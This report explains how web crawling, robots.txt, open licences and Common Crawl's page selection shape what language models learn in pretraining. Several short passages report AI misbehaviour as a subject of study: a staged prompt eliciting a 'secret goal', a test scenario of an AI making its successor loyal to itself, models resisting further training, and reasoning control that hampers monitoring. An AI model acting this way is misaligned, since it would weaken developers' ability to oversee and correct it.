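# How open data policies and web crawling norms shaped what language models learn in pretraining

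## How web pages become training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies train the models on an enormous collection of writing, and the largest part usually comes from public web pages, such as news sites, forums, encyclopedias, manuals, shops and personal pages. Few people wrote those pages with machines in mind. The pages entered training collections because their owners had left them open to copying and a handful of organisations copied them in bulk and gave the copies away. Since 2023, many websites have begun to refuse this copying. The effect of this supply of text on what models know is fairly easy to see, but its effect on their opinions and conduct, and on developers' power to correct them, is harder to establish.

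### What a model takes from text

Developers call such a collection a corpus and measure it in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, usually a word or part of one. Training begins with pretraining, by far the longest stage, in which the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that does come next and computes a penalty, the loss. For a document of T tokens, the average loss is

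L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T.

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token xₜ, given all the tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 for a token assigned a probability of 1 in 2 and 4.61 for one assigned 1 in 100. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this with batch after batch of text, for trillions of tokens.

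A model lowers its loss only by better predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true or decent. Over a whole corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows each context. To get close to that, the model has to learn a good deal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a program can reliably complete a worked answer to 347 × 28 only if it has learned long multiplication. It must also learn style, because a court judgment and a teenager's forum post continue differently. The same applies to opinions. If four in five editorials in one group of newspapers oppose a tax, the best prediction for an unfinished editorial from that group is opposition, at about 80 percent, and for a rival group it may be the reverse. The model therefore learns who tends to say what, which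 is more useful for prediction than one average view.

Marks and colleagues observe that to continue an argument on a web forum, a model has to simulate the people in it, with their goals, tempers and habits of speech. They call these simulated characters personas, and include among them AI systems, both real and fictional. In one demonstration, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 what set it apart from other assistants and supplied the start of its private reasoning, which broke off at the mention of a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal for runaway machines in writing about AI. The researchers think it extremely implausible that Claude learned this from Anthropic's later training. The staged prompt shows which goal the model associates with an AI that has a secret, but it is poor evidence of what Claude pursues in ordinary use.

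Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any document but has no settled role. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, then reinforce answers they judge helpful and accurate and discourage harmful ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models. The larger version took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training.

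Researchers disagree about how much those nine days can undo. Marks and colleagues describe a view in which post-training selects and refines a character that the model can already play, although they are unsure how complete this account is. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining several models on corpora that differed only in what they contained about AI. Identical post-training reduced the differences in the models' behaviour but did not eliminate them. The team uses the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and went through lighter post-training than a commercial assistant does.

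### Five decisions about one page

When a gardener publishes a page about pruning apple trees on her own small site, five decisions affect whether it becomes training data for a language model. She chooses the licence and, unless her hosting company does it for her, the instructions to crawlers. Organisations she has probably never dealt with make the other three decisions.

Copyright covers a web page from the moment it is written. The owner can add an open licence, such as the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which gives standing permission to copy and reuse the work. Most owners add nothing, and companies copy their pages anyway, on legal grounds that many rightsholders dispute. Licences matter more for some kinds of material than others. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists what went into the corpus behind OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The code came from permissively licensed repositories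 on the software platform GitHub, whereas web pages had to pass heuristic filters and rank in the top tenth on a quality score. For Olmo 3, Ai2's team found useful mathematics datasets that lacked a permissive licence, so it generated artificial text modelled on them, which kept the original wording out of the corpus but brought in much of the substance.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and identifies itself by name. OpenAI's is called GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Ai2's AI2Bot. Site owners list which crawlers may fetch which pages in a file called robots.txt, a convention from 1994. Compliance is voluntary, but all three organisations say their crawlers comply, Anthropic with the qualification "where appropriate".

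A site's refusal of GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, does not apply to crawlers run by other organizations. Common Crawl, a US nonprofit founded in 2007, copies part of the web with its crawler, CCBot, and gives the copies away. If a site owner refuses GPTBot but not CCBot, her pages can still reach OpenAI through Common Crawl's archive. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI commits to applying GPTBot refusals to public web datasets too, where it has those signals for the domains concerned. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5 and uses the same official form, describes only how ClaudeBot, Anthropic's own crawler, handles refusals.

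No crawler covers the whole web, so a page that is open to every crawler may still never be visited. Common Crawl's automated process favours domains that many other sites link to, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). A gardener's site with links from only a dozen others has a poor chance of being crawled. The archive therefore leans toward English and away from communities with little presence online.

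Whoever builds the corpus then decides what to keep. Common Crawl deliberately leaves this to others; it does not remove hate speech, for instance, because some researchers want to study it. Olmo 3's web corpus began with 104 Common Crawl releases, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rules that removed spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length, heavy repetition and text not in English left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion reached the final training mix. That is one in eighty of the original documents, but the ratio overstates how selective the process was, because repeated crawls fetch the same pages and exact copies alone made up 67 percent of the documents that passed the rules. About a third of the deduplicated documents reached the final mix. A small classifier had scored each of them by its similarity to collections of instructions, explanations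 and chatbot conversations, so pages in other languages were removed before anything measured their quality.

The model's developer sets a mixture weight for each kind of source, the share of training tokens that comes from it. This weight can differ widely from the source's share of the stored text, as Ettinger and colleagues' token counts show.

| Source in Olmo 3's corpus | Share of stored tokens | Share of training tokens | Average passes over each stored token |
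|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific preprints with formulas | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

To find these weights, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and scored them on a set of test tasks. It used the scores to fit equations that predict how an untried mixture would perform, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average, limiting each source to roughly four to seven repetitions. Among the web pages, the chosen mixture gave science and software a far larger share than they have on the web itself, and other topics a smaller one.

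Quality scores are used again here to decide how often each page appears. In one of the team's examples, the bottom 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. Each repetition adds the page's tokens to the loss again, so a repeated page has more influence on the parameters, although the gain fades after a handful of repeats. Candidate mixtures were judged on ability at tasks such as mathematics, programming and answering questions, so any opinions or habits of conduct that came with the chosen pages were by-products.

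### Values, bias and controllability

A model's values are the stances and conduct it favours when it has more than one option. Using the word does not imply that the model has an inner life. Tice and colleagues measured values in this sense with 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The share of bad choices is easy to calculate and compare between models, but a model's choices on a questionnaire may differ from what it does with real tools and a long task.

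Bias is a systematic tilt in whose language, views or facts a model reproduces. A model that is reliable on American law but regularly makes mistakes about Kenyan law is biased, whereas a single mistake about Kenyan law is just an error. Bias can arise without anyone intending it, because a crawler that follows links and a filter that keeps only English both produce a tilt even when they work exactly as designed. A model with good values can also be biased, since it may respond courteously to every user and still have learned much more from one country's newspapers than from another's.

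Controllability is how far developers can steer, restrict or correct a model after pretraining. This includes making it follow instructions, keeping it from using dangerous knowledge, and permanently removing bad habits. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which models resisted further training and reverted toward tendencies from pretraining. If that holds widely, the contents of the corpus limit what post-training can fix. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra uses the word in a narrower and nearly opposite sense, to mean the model's ability to control its own written reasoning. That ability makes the model harder for developers to monitor.

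### What the companies disclose

Researchers need the training corpus to trace what a model learned back to particular pages, but the leading AI companies do not publish theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether they disclosed the name of their crawler and their largest data sources, and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect stricter questions, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its data well enough for others to replicate it. Companies that let anyone download their models may still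 not publish the corpus; DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their models' parameters and averaged 30 points.

Legislators have tried to compel disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form, which is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline". California has a similar statute. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and no details of particular datasets.

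Developers disclose little detail on the European form. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra's training data included more than ten trillion tokens of text, from sources including Common Crawl, pages fetched by GPTBot, material from partners and synthetic text from its own earlier models. It describes the crawled sites only by type, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is similar but also lists "acquired physical texts". In its technical report for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the training data a "proprietary mix".

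The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Most cited Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders cannot look up which pages were available. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and the group could not find summaries for 46 models. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A and an A+.

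The gap matters more because at least one company regards pretraining data as a way to shape a model's behavior. OpenAI lists the composition of its pretraining data among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra, but its overview doesn't indicate what changed.

Most direct evidence therefore comes from open corpora such as Ai2's, where anyone can search the pages, count them, or train a second model without some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common Crawl, so findings about what its archive contains or leaves out have some relevance to their models too. Findings about proportions are less applicable to the leading models, because the companies add partners' archives, users' conversations and large amounts of synthetic text, and don't disclose their filters or mixture weights.

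## Open licences, open access and robots.txt, 1994 to 2018

By 2018, when developers began to build web-scale corpora, a large amount of good text was already free to copy. Encyclopedia volunteers, medical research funders, physicists, programmers and the US Congress had all contributed to it for reasons unrelated to language models. Website owners and crawler operators had also settled on a convention that crawlers could visit any page unless its host objected.

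### Robots.txt

In 1993 and 1994 the first crawlers, then known as robots, annoyed server operators. According to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others downloaded temporary files, followed very deep directory trees, or triggered scripts that recorded votes. In *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Gary Illyes of Google traces the protocol to Martijn Koster, a webmaster whose own site had been overwhelmed by crawlers. Koster circulated a proposal in 1993, and most robot developers agreed on a version of it on 30 June 1994. Koster (1994) announced it three days later and wrote that most robots in operation already used it or that their developers had promised to do so soon.

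The site's administrator puts a plain text file at a fixed address, /robots.txt, and a robot reads it before fetching anything else. This example follows one in the 1994 standard:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /tmp/
Disallow: /cyberworld/map/
```

The first line names the robot the rules apply to, and the asterisk stands for every robot that the file does not name elsewhere. Each of the other lines gives the beginning of an address, and robots should fetch nothing that starts that way. In a comment, Koster describes the map directory as "an infinite virtual URL space", in which a robot could go on fetching for ever. The administrator can admit one trusted robot everywhere by adding its name followed by an empty Disallow line. A single slash after Disallow closes the whole site.

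Koster wanted something that any site could adopt at once. *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (Koster, 1996) explains that his design ruled out changes to servers or to the programs that visit them. A text file met that requirement, but it cannot block crawlers. Two other features mattered little in 1994 but became important later. Robots may treat a site with no robots.txt as open, even if its owner has never heard of crawlers. And only a server's administrator can edit the file, so people who write on someone else's site have no say in what it allows.

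The convention had no official status for 28 years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309, a proposed standard. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) added an Allow line and specified that when rules conflict, the one with the longest matching address applies, so a site can open a directory but close one file inside it. It also lets a crawler fetch anything if the server reports that robots.txt does not exist, but requires the crawler to treat the whole site as closed if the server breaks down.

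Crawlers are "requested to honor" robots.txt rules, but the rules "are not a form of access authorization", Koster and colleagues write. The rules cover only which crawlers may fetch which addresses. A crawler should describe its purpose when it identifies itself, but the file has no line that lets an owner allow a visit for one purpose and refuse it for another. The standard also doesn't limit what crawlers do with the pages they fetch or how long they keep them, although it says they should not rely on a saved copy of robots.txt for more than 24 hours. Most owners did not mind these gaps while the main crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent visitors to their sites in exchange for fetching pages. Signals that address AI training date from after 2019.

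### The text that five policies released

Robots.txt covered only whether a crawler should fetch a page. Copyright law or the owner had to permit republishing the text or sharing it in a dataset.

Creative Commons, a US nonprofit, issued its first licences on 16 December 2002. The press release, Creative Commons (2002), describes the licences as a way for copyright holders to tell others, in a form software can also read, that their works are free to copy under specific conditions. An author can require credit, forbid commercial use or adaptations, or allow adaptations only under the same licence, a condition called share-alike. Wikipedia began in 2001 under a licence written for software manuals and moved in 2009 to the Creative Commons licence that requires credit and share-alike. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that grew out of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow,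 applied the same kind of licence to its users' posts. Both offered their text as bulk downloads, so developers could get all of it without a crawler.

Researchers earn nothing from their journal articles and want people to read them, but journals charged for access. The 2002 Budapest Open Access Initiative called for literature that anyone could read, copy and distribute without charge. Under its definition of open access, users may also index the articles with a crawler, "pass them as data to software" and put them to any other legal use. According to the initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, authors would give up payment but could keep their intellectual property rights.

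Funders then made free access a condition of their grants. From 2008, the US National Institutes of Health required researchers it funded to deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for release within a year of publication. The mandate required less than the Budapest definition of open access. Many papers in PubMed Central are free to read but remain under ordinary copyright, and the archive permits bulk downloading only for certain collections.

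Preprint servers made papers available even earlier. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 so that colleagues could share papers before a journal had accepted them. Its standard terms let arXiv distribute a paper but give nobody else the right to republish it. arXiv is unusually useful to developers, though, because many authors upload their papers' source files, in which formulas are written out as text. Formulas are often garbled when text is extracted from a PDF.

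US government works needed no licence, because federal law excludes them from copyright. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which assembled training text with a clear legal status, cites that provision and *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, a 2020 Supreme Court ruling. The court held that judges and legislators cannot own copyright in what they write as part of their duties, which covers state as well as federal court opinions. Private applicants write patents, but the US patent office publishes them in full and treats their text as generally free of copyright restrictions.

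The legal status of other official text is less certain. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, includes about 11 billion tokens from the websites of US governments below the federal level. These governments can hold copyright, but *MixtureVitae* argues that the risk is lower, though not zero, because they normally mean such pages for the public and a free dataset does not compete with them. In Britain the state owns copyright in what its departments write, and material on gov.uk, the government's main website, is free to reuse because ministers chose to release it under the Open Government Licence. US federal text was free automatically, while many other governments had to act first, so a developer who used only free text would have found American legal and administrative text easier to collect than other countries'.

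Programmers had been sharing their work the longest. The GNU General Public License, from 1989, lets anyone copy and change a program, but modified versions they distribute must carry the same licence. Permissive licences such as MIT's require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Under the Open Source Definition of 1998, a licence that forbids use in a particular field does not count as open source. After 2008 programmers put much of this code on GitHub, where one program could collect millions of projects.

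Papers and code carry more weight in training than their volume suggests, as Olmo 3's mixture weights showed. Those weights are only a rough guide to what the policies contributed, because they include government pages under web pages, and a paper that is free to download may not have an open licence. The total stock of open material is large in any case. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gathered about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text and code.

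### Tests on British government text

A language model does not necessarily learn from text that has an open licence. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London nonprofit that promotes open data, tested this for the British government in two experiments.

In the first, researchers applied machine unlearning to several existing models. This is a further round of training meant to erase what a model learned from particular pages, in this case government websites. They then compared the models' answers to questions about public services before and after. The websites were important, though more for some subjects than others. Unlearning takes far less computation than training a second model without the pages, but it is a cruder test. It can damage related knowledge that came from elsewhere, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

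The second experiment concerned data.gov.uk, the portal where departments publish statistics as datasets. Models correctly referred to the portal's figures in five of 195 test queries. The ODI attributes this to the portal's use of a catalogue standard that Common Crawl does not fully support, which leaves models relying on less authoritative sources. That is plausible, but a model may also fail to reproduce a number that appears once in a table, even if the table was in its training corpus. Under either explanation, openly licensing spreadsheets contributed much less to what models learned than openly licensing pages of prose.

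Publishing information as prose does not guarantee that language models will answer questions about it accurately either. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a language model write questions about them in the voices of different citizens, in the style of posts on advice forums such as Reddit. After cleaning, they had 22,066 questions with reference answers. They put questions to 11 models and checked the claims in each reply against the official information. The models were generally accurate, but the quality of their answers varied widely, and they seldom declined to answer.

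Some of the mistakes would cost people money. The ODI's examples include an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with the false claim that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In a reply to a pregnant woman, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. When the researchers gave models sample answers to imitate, the replies became shorter and less accurate. The ODI infers that models do not give gov.uk priority over other sources. The benchmark cannot confirm this while most of the models' corpora remain secret, but the inference is consistent with pretraining, which applies the same loss to a forum post about benefits as to the official guidance.

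### Free to read and free to train on

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who had campaigned for openness for years found that they disagreed about its purpose.

Stephanie Decker, a professor of strategy at Birmingham Business School, wrote about this disappointment in 2025 on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. She accepts that open access licences allow machine learning, but objects that researchers chose them to reach human readers, not to supply commercial AI companies with free material. A model blends each paper with many others, so its answers rarely lead back to an author. If another researcher then cites the answer, the original source goes uncited, which Decker calls "citation laundering". Since academic careers depend on citations, she proposes that licences require AI tools trained on open papers to be able to cite them.

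Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, who dislikes generative AI, wrote that unwelcome uses had to be accepted because the public had paid for the research, so the public, including companies, could use it. Someone at a British business school disputed that the public had paid, since foreign students' fees fund much of the work done there. Another commenter worried that if good research stays out of the corpora, models will pick up the biases of whoever publishes most on the free web, including governments and political groups with an agenda.

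The founding documents support Decker's critics on access. The Budapest declaration mentioned software as a recipient of the articles twenty years before ChatGPT, so its drafters had at least considered non-human readers. But the declaration also upheld authors' right to be properly acknowledged and cited, which most chatbot answers fail to do, so Decker's objection is much stronger as a complaint about credit than about copying.

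In the essay *Wait, not like that*, Molly White, a technology writer and longtime Wikipedia editor, argues that many contributors who dislike how their free work is used are wrong to try to restrict it. White argues that stricter licences will not help, because no licence can exclude every unwelcome use and still leave a work free, and AI companies have trained on fully copyrighted works anyway. Paywalls and tests for human visitors shut out the readers whom contributors wanted to reach. White sees no loss if a Wikipedia editor's work helps a chatbot teach a child how carbon dioxide traps heat.

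White thinks the danger is to the projects themselves. Crawlers load Wikipedia's servers with traffic that its donors pay for. Chatbots that answer without naming Wikipedia also deprive it of visitors, some of whom would have become editors or donors. White compares the AI companies to vampires destroying their own food supply. She wants agreements that make them pay for the load and give credit, similar to Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid high-volume service for Wikipedia's content. She also suggests that contributors could bargain collectively, as unions do.

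In an interview for *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, raised the concern that leading companies may gain the most from open datasets because they have the computing power to train the largest models on them. Offering data to everyone on the same terms can therefore widen these companies' lead over everyone else.

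Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, has replied to these complaints that a licence's conditions bind only people who need its permission. If the law already lets a company train on copyrighted works, a licence requirement to give credit or avoid commercial use does not bind that company. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) concluded that copyright law often permits training. Courts have disagreed. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, lists one US decision that training was fair use, another that it was not, and a German ruling that ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing and reproducing song lyrics.

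A stricter licence therefore mostly hinders people. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, now recommends a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptation. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) calls such moves "defensive enclosure" and warns that they harm human collaboration. Creative Commons reviewed its own advice in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026) and still recommends that authors pick the most flexible licence that suits their purpose. According to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025), the literary scholar Martin Paul Eve also expects little legal protection for academic work, but he sees a use for share-alike, which would oblige commercial publishers that absorb open material to open their own.

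Creative Commons has changed its mind about what to offer besides licences. In 2019, after IBM had used openly licensed photographs from Flickr in a facial recognition dataset, the organisation said that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or policing research ethics. Its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, recalls the episode in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) and still holds that view. In June 2025 the organisation announced CC Signals, a set of standard requests to AI developers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft had four requests, including one for credit, and a creator could attach up to two to a file. Within a year, after consulting its supporters, the organisation had concluded that requests without enforcement do not shift power.

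Creative Commons could have rewritten its licences instead, and its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains why it decided against that for now. The licences deliberately cover only copyright, so that anyone who sees the label knows the terms. Creative Commons' supporters also disagree, perhaps irreconcilably, about whether any control over uses outside copyright is a betrayal or a duty.

It is now developing a standard contract for bulk access. A library or archive would let AI developers download its whole collection if they accepted conditions such as attribution, and public-interest uses would be exempt. Hollich expects public testing to begin in early 2027. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue that this kind of compromise is urgent because AI companies are securing data through exclusive deals while publishers close off their sites, leaving researchers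 and archives without access to either.

Like White's proposal, the contract binds whoever signs it, whatever a court decides about copyright, but a company has a reason to sign only if the collection offers something it cannot crawl for free. Wikipedia, which changes every minute, can sell a fast and reliable feed, but an archive of old papers or photographs has less to offer. The terms come largely too late for text released before 2018, since copies are already in circulation and an author cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence.

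## Common Crawl and how it chooses pages, from 2007

By the time developers wanted web text in bulk, plenty of it was open to copying, but crawling billions of pages is expensive and difficult. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has crawled the web since 2008 and given the results away. According to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl cites, at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. The way Common Crawl chooses pages has therefore limited what many models could learn.

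Much of what outsiders know about Common Crawl comes from Stefan Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). Baack, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each. He also read the organisation's website, the engineer's slides, mailing-list discussions and old interviews with the founder. This is good evidence of what the staff intended and how they understand their crawler. It can't show how well the archive represents the web, because Baack did not measure its contents. He also did not interview the developers who use it or look closely at crawls from before 2017. The Mozilla Foundation's report on Common Crawl summarises the same research, so it is not an independent source. Common Crawl's statistics and its engineers' answers to users' technical questions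 fill some of the gaps.

### An answer to Google

Gil Elbaz co-founded Applied Semantics, whose software matched advertisements to the text of web pages. Google bought the company in 2003, and Elbaz stayed until 2007. He later said he left because he feared Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted a "neutral data company" to supply everyone else, and he founded two organisations with that aim. Factual, a business, sold cleaned-up data about places to customers such as Microsoft. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gave away raw copies of web pages, which users had to clean themselves.

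Common Crawl's aim was to "lower the barrier" to using the web as a dataset, not to train AI. Sebastian Nagel, who had just become its crawl engineer, described this aim in a software conference talk, *Crawling the Web for Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2016). He argued that innovation comes from using data and rarely from new ways of collecting it. Common Crawl's director similarly told Baack that without Common Crawl, a researcher whose study needs a billion pages would have to build and run a crawler before starting.

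For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were researchers in many fields. Elbaz paid nearly all the costs, which totaled only about $4 million up to 2022, according to tax filings. Common Crawl had one employee in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Language model developers then became its main users. The director described 15 years as "a sleepy project" followed by alarm at what the staff had helped to start. About 18 people work there now.

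Whether the archive has achieved Elbaz's aim is debatable. Baack credits it with making research possible outside the richest companies, since the most open language models came from groups that could not have collected terabytes of web pages themselves. But Google, OpenAI and Meta could take the same pages for free and also had their own crawlers.

### Where the addresses come from

A crawler starts from a set of web addresses and finds others by following links. Common Crawl's first crawler ranked pages with PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. In 2012 the search engine blekko donated information about pages it had crawled between February and October of that year, which helped Common Crawl avoid spam. For several years afterwards, the crawl depended mostly on donated lists of pages.

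The donated lists of addresses reflected the donors' choices of pages. In the 2015 mailing-list discussion *Crawling Strategy of newer Crawls*, a user named Christian Buck observed that the crawls built on blekko's addresses seemed strongly biased toward English compared with the 2012 crawl. Regular donations had already stopped in early 2015. Common Crawl's statistics show that successive crawls then covered fewer different addresses, until the organisation became able to find new ones itself in autumn 2016.

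Since then, Common Crawl has found new addresses in three ways. It collects links from the pages it fetches in the main crawl, and it uses sitemaps, which are files that many websites publish to list their own pages. Just before each main crawl, it also runs a smaller side crawl that explores outward from the homepages of highly ranked sites. Common Crawl has described one side crawl that went up to six links from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, and also started from two million pages in 130 languages.

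The addresses go into a database called CrawlDB, which held 25 billion of them in August 2023. An address drops out if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. A site's rank determines the maximum number of addresses it can have in the database.

### Ranking sites by their links

Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from all the others. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula, which amounts to

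H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over every other domain u.

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain u to domain v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no route to v adds nothing.

Suppose the web consisted of three sites, belonging to a newspaper, a garden club and a gardener. The gardener and the club both link to the newspaper, and the newspaper links to the club. The newspaper scores 2, with 1 for each link to it. The club scores 1.5, with 1 for the newspaper's link and 1/2 for the gardener's site, which reaches it through the newspaper. The gardener's site scores 0 because no site links to it, and outgoing links don't count. If the club then links to the gardener's site, that site gets 1 for the club's link and 1/2 for the newspaper, which reaches it through the club. Its score becomes 1.5, the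 same as the club's.

The real calculation covers about 120 million domains, and at that scale one link from a popular site can greatly raise a site's score. If most domains can reach the popular site in three steps, they can reach any site it links to in at most four, so that site scores about three-quarters as much. A spammer who links 1,000 new sites to a shop adds at most 1,000 points to the shop's score, while a domain four steps from 100 million others gets 25 million points from them. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because spam sites have so little effect on it. PageRank passes scores along links, so a ring of spam sites can inflate its members' scores. A spammer can still abuse harmonic centrality by buying one link from a popular site, which brings most of that site's score.

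A ranking that resists spam does not necessarily put the most informative sites at the top, and the engineers admit that they cannot test whether it does. Behrendt (2022) asked about gaps in the archive in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*. Greg Lindahl, now the organisation's chief technology officer, recalled being asked at blekko to measure how good its crawler's choices were, and said he never found a way to do it. Nagel had compared harmonic centrality with other public rankings and felt unable to say which was better. He used it because the others stopped at a million sites and he had to rank tens of millions.

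### How a page gets into a crawl

Each domain passes its score down to its pages. Nagel explained the rest of the selection in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, who was planning a language model that would learn from each new crawl:

1. The program starts with the page's score. It adds a little for every day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never fetched the page.
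2. It subtracts a little for every day since the crawler last came across the address, and a further amount if the last visit found the page missing or unchanged.
3. It discards addresses whose result falls below a threshold.
4. It sorts each site's remaining addresses by score and takes them from the top until the site reaches its limit for that crawl.

These steps are deterministic, but chance affects an earlier one, in which the program decides which newly found addresses to store in CrawlDB. According to Baack, the threshold changes with a monthly quota, which the director justified as a trade-off between size and quality. The director thought that about three billion pages gave "a pretty good sampling" and that ten times as many would have brought in more junk.

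CCBot then fetches the chosen pages, obeying each site's robots.txt and spacing out its requests. The August 2026 crawl took two weeks. Facebook has long blocked CCBot, and *The New York Times* and many other sites began blocking it after AI companies started using the archive. Publishers have also sent Common Crawl legal requests to opt out.

Common Crawl publishes its crawls in three main formats. WARC files hold everything the server sent, including the page's HTML code. WAT files hold descriptive data and the links, and WET files hold only the plain text. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed WARC files (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes) and 5.84 tebibytes of WET files, so the text is a small part of what the crawler collects. The release also includes the robots.txt files, which let researchers trace which sites refused which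 crawlers and when. Amazon hosts all of this for free.

Some of the archive's gaps exist for legal reasons. Baack describes its design as a compromise between large-scale analysis and fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site, rarely keeps images or PDFs, and packages pages in a way that makes them awkward to read one at a time. Most academic papers circulate as PDFs, so developers who want many of them need another source, as Olmo 3's developers did. Long pages also lost their endings, because until March 2025 the crawler cut off any file after one mebibyte, or about a million characters of plain English text including the page's code (Common Crawl, 2026). The limit is now five mebibytes.

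### What a crawl contains

Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl has 2.2 billion pages, about a third fewer than the 3.35 billion it collected in late 2022. The full archive had reached 194.9 billion page captures by October 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). That total counts a page again each time the crawler returns to it.

The ten largest domains together supplied only 1.6 percent of the pages in the December 2025 crawl. The table gives Common Crawl's figures for some well-known domains.

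| Domain | Pages | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com (Google's blog host) | 19.4 million | 0.89% |
| wikipedia.org | 4.3 million | 0.20% |
| fandom.com (fan encyclopedias) | 1.4 million | 0.07% |
| made-in-china.com (wholesale goods) | 1.4 million | 0.06% |
| europa.eu (European Union) | 1.3 million | 0.06% |
| nih.gov (US medical research) | 637,000 | 0.03% |
| youtube.com | 274,000 | 0.01% |
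| kremlin.ru (Russian presidency) | 158,000 | 0.007% |
| cbsnews.com | 151,000 | 0.007% |

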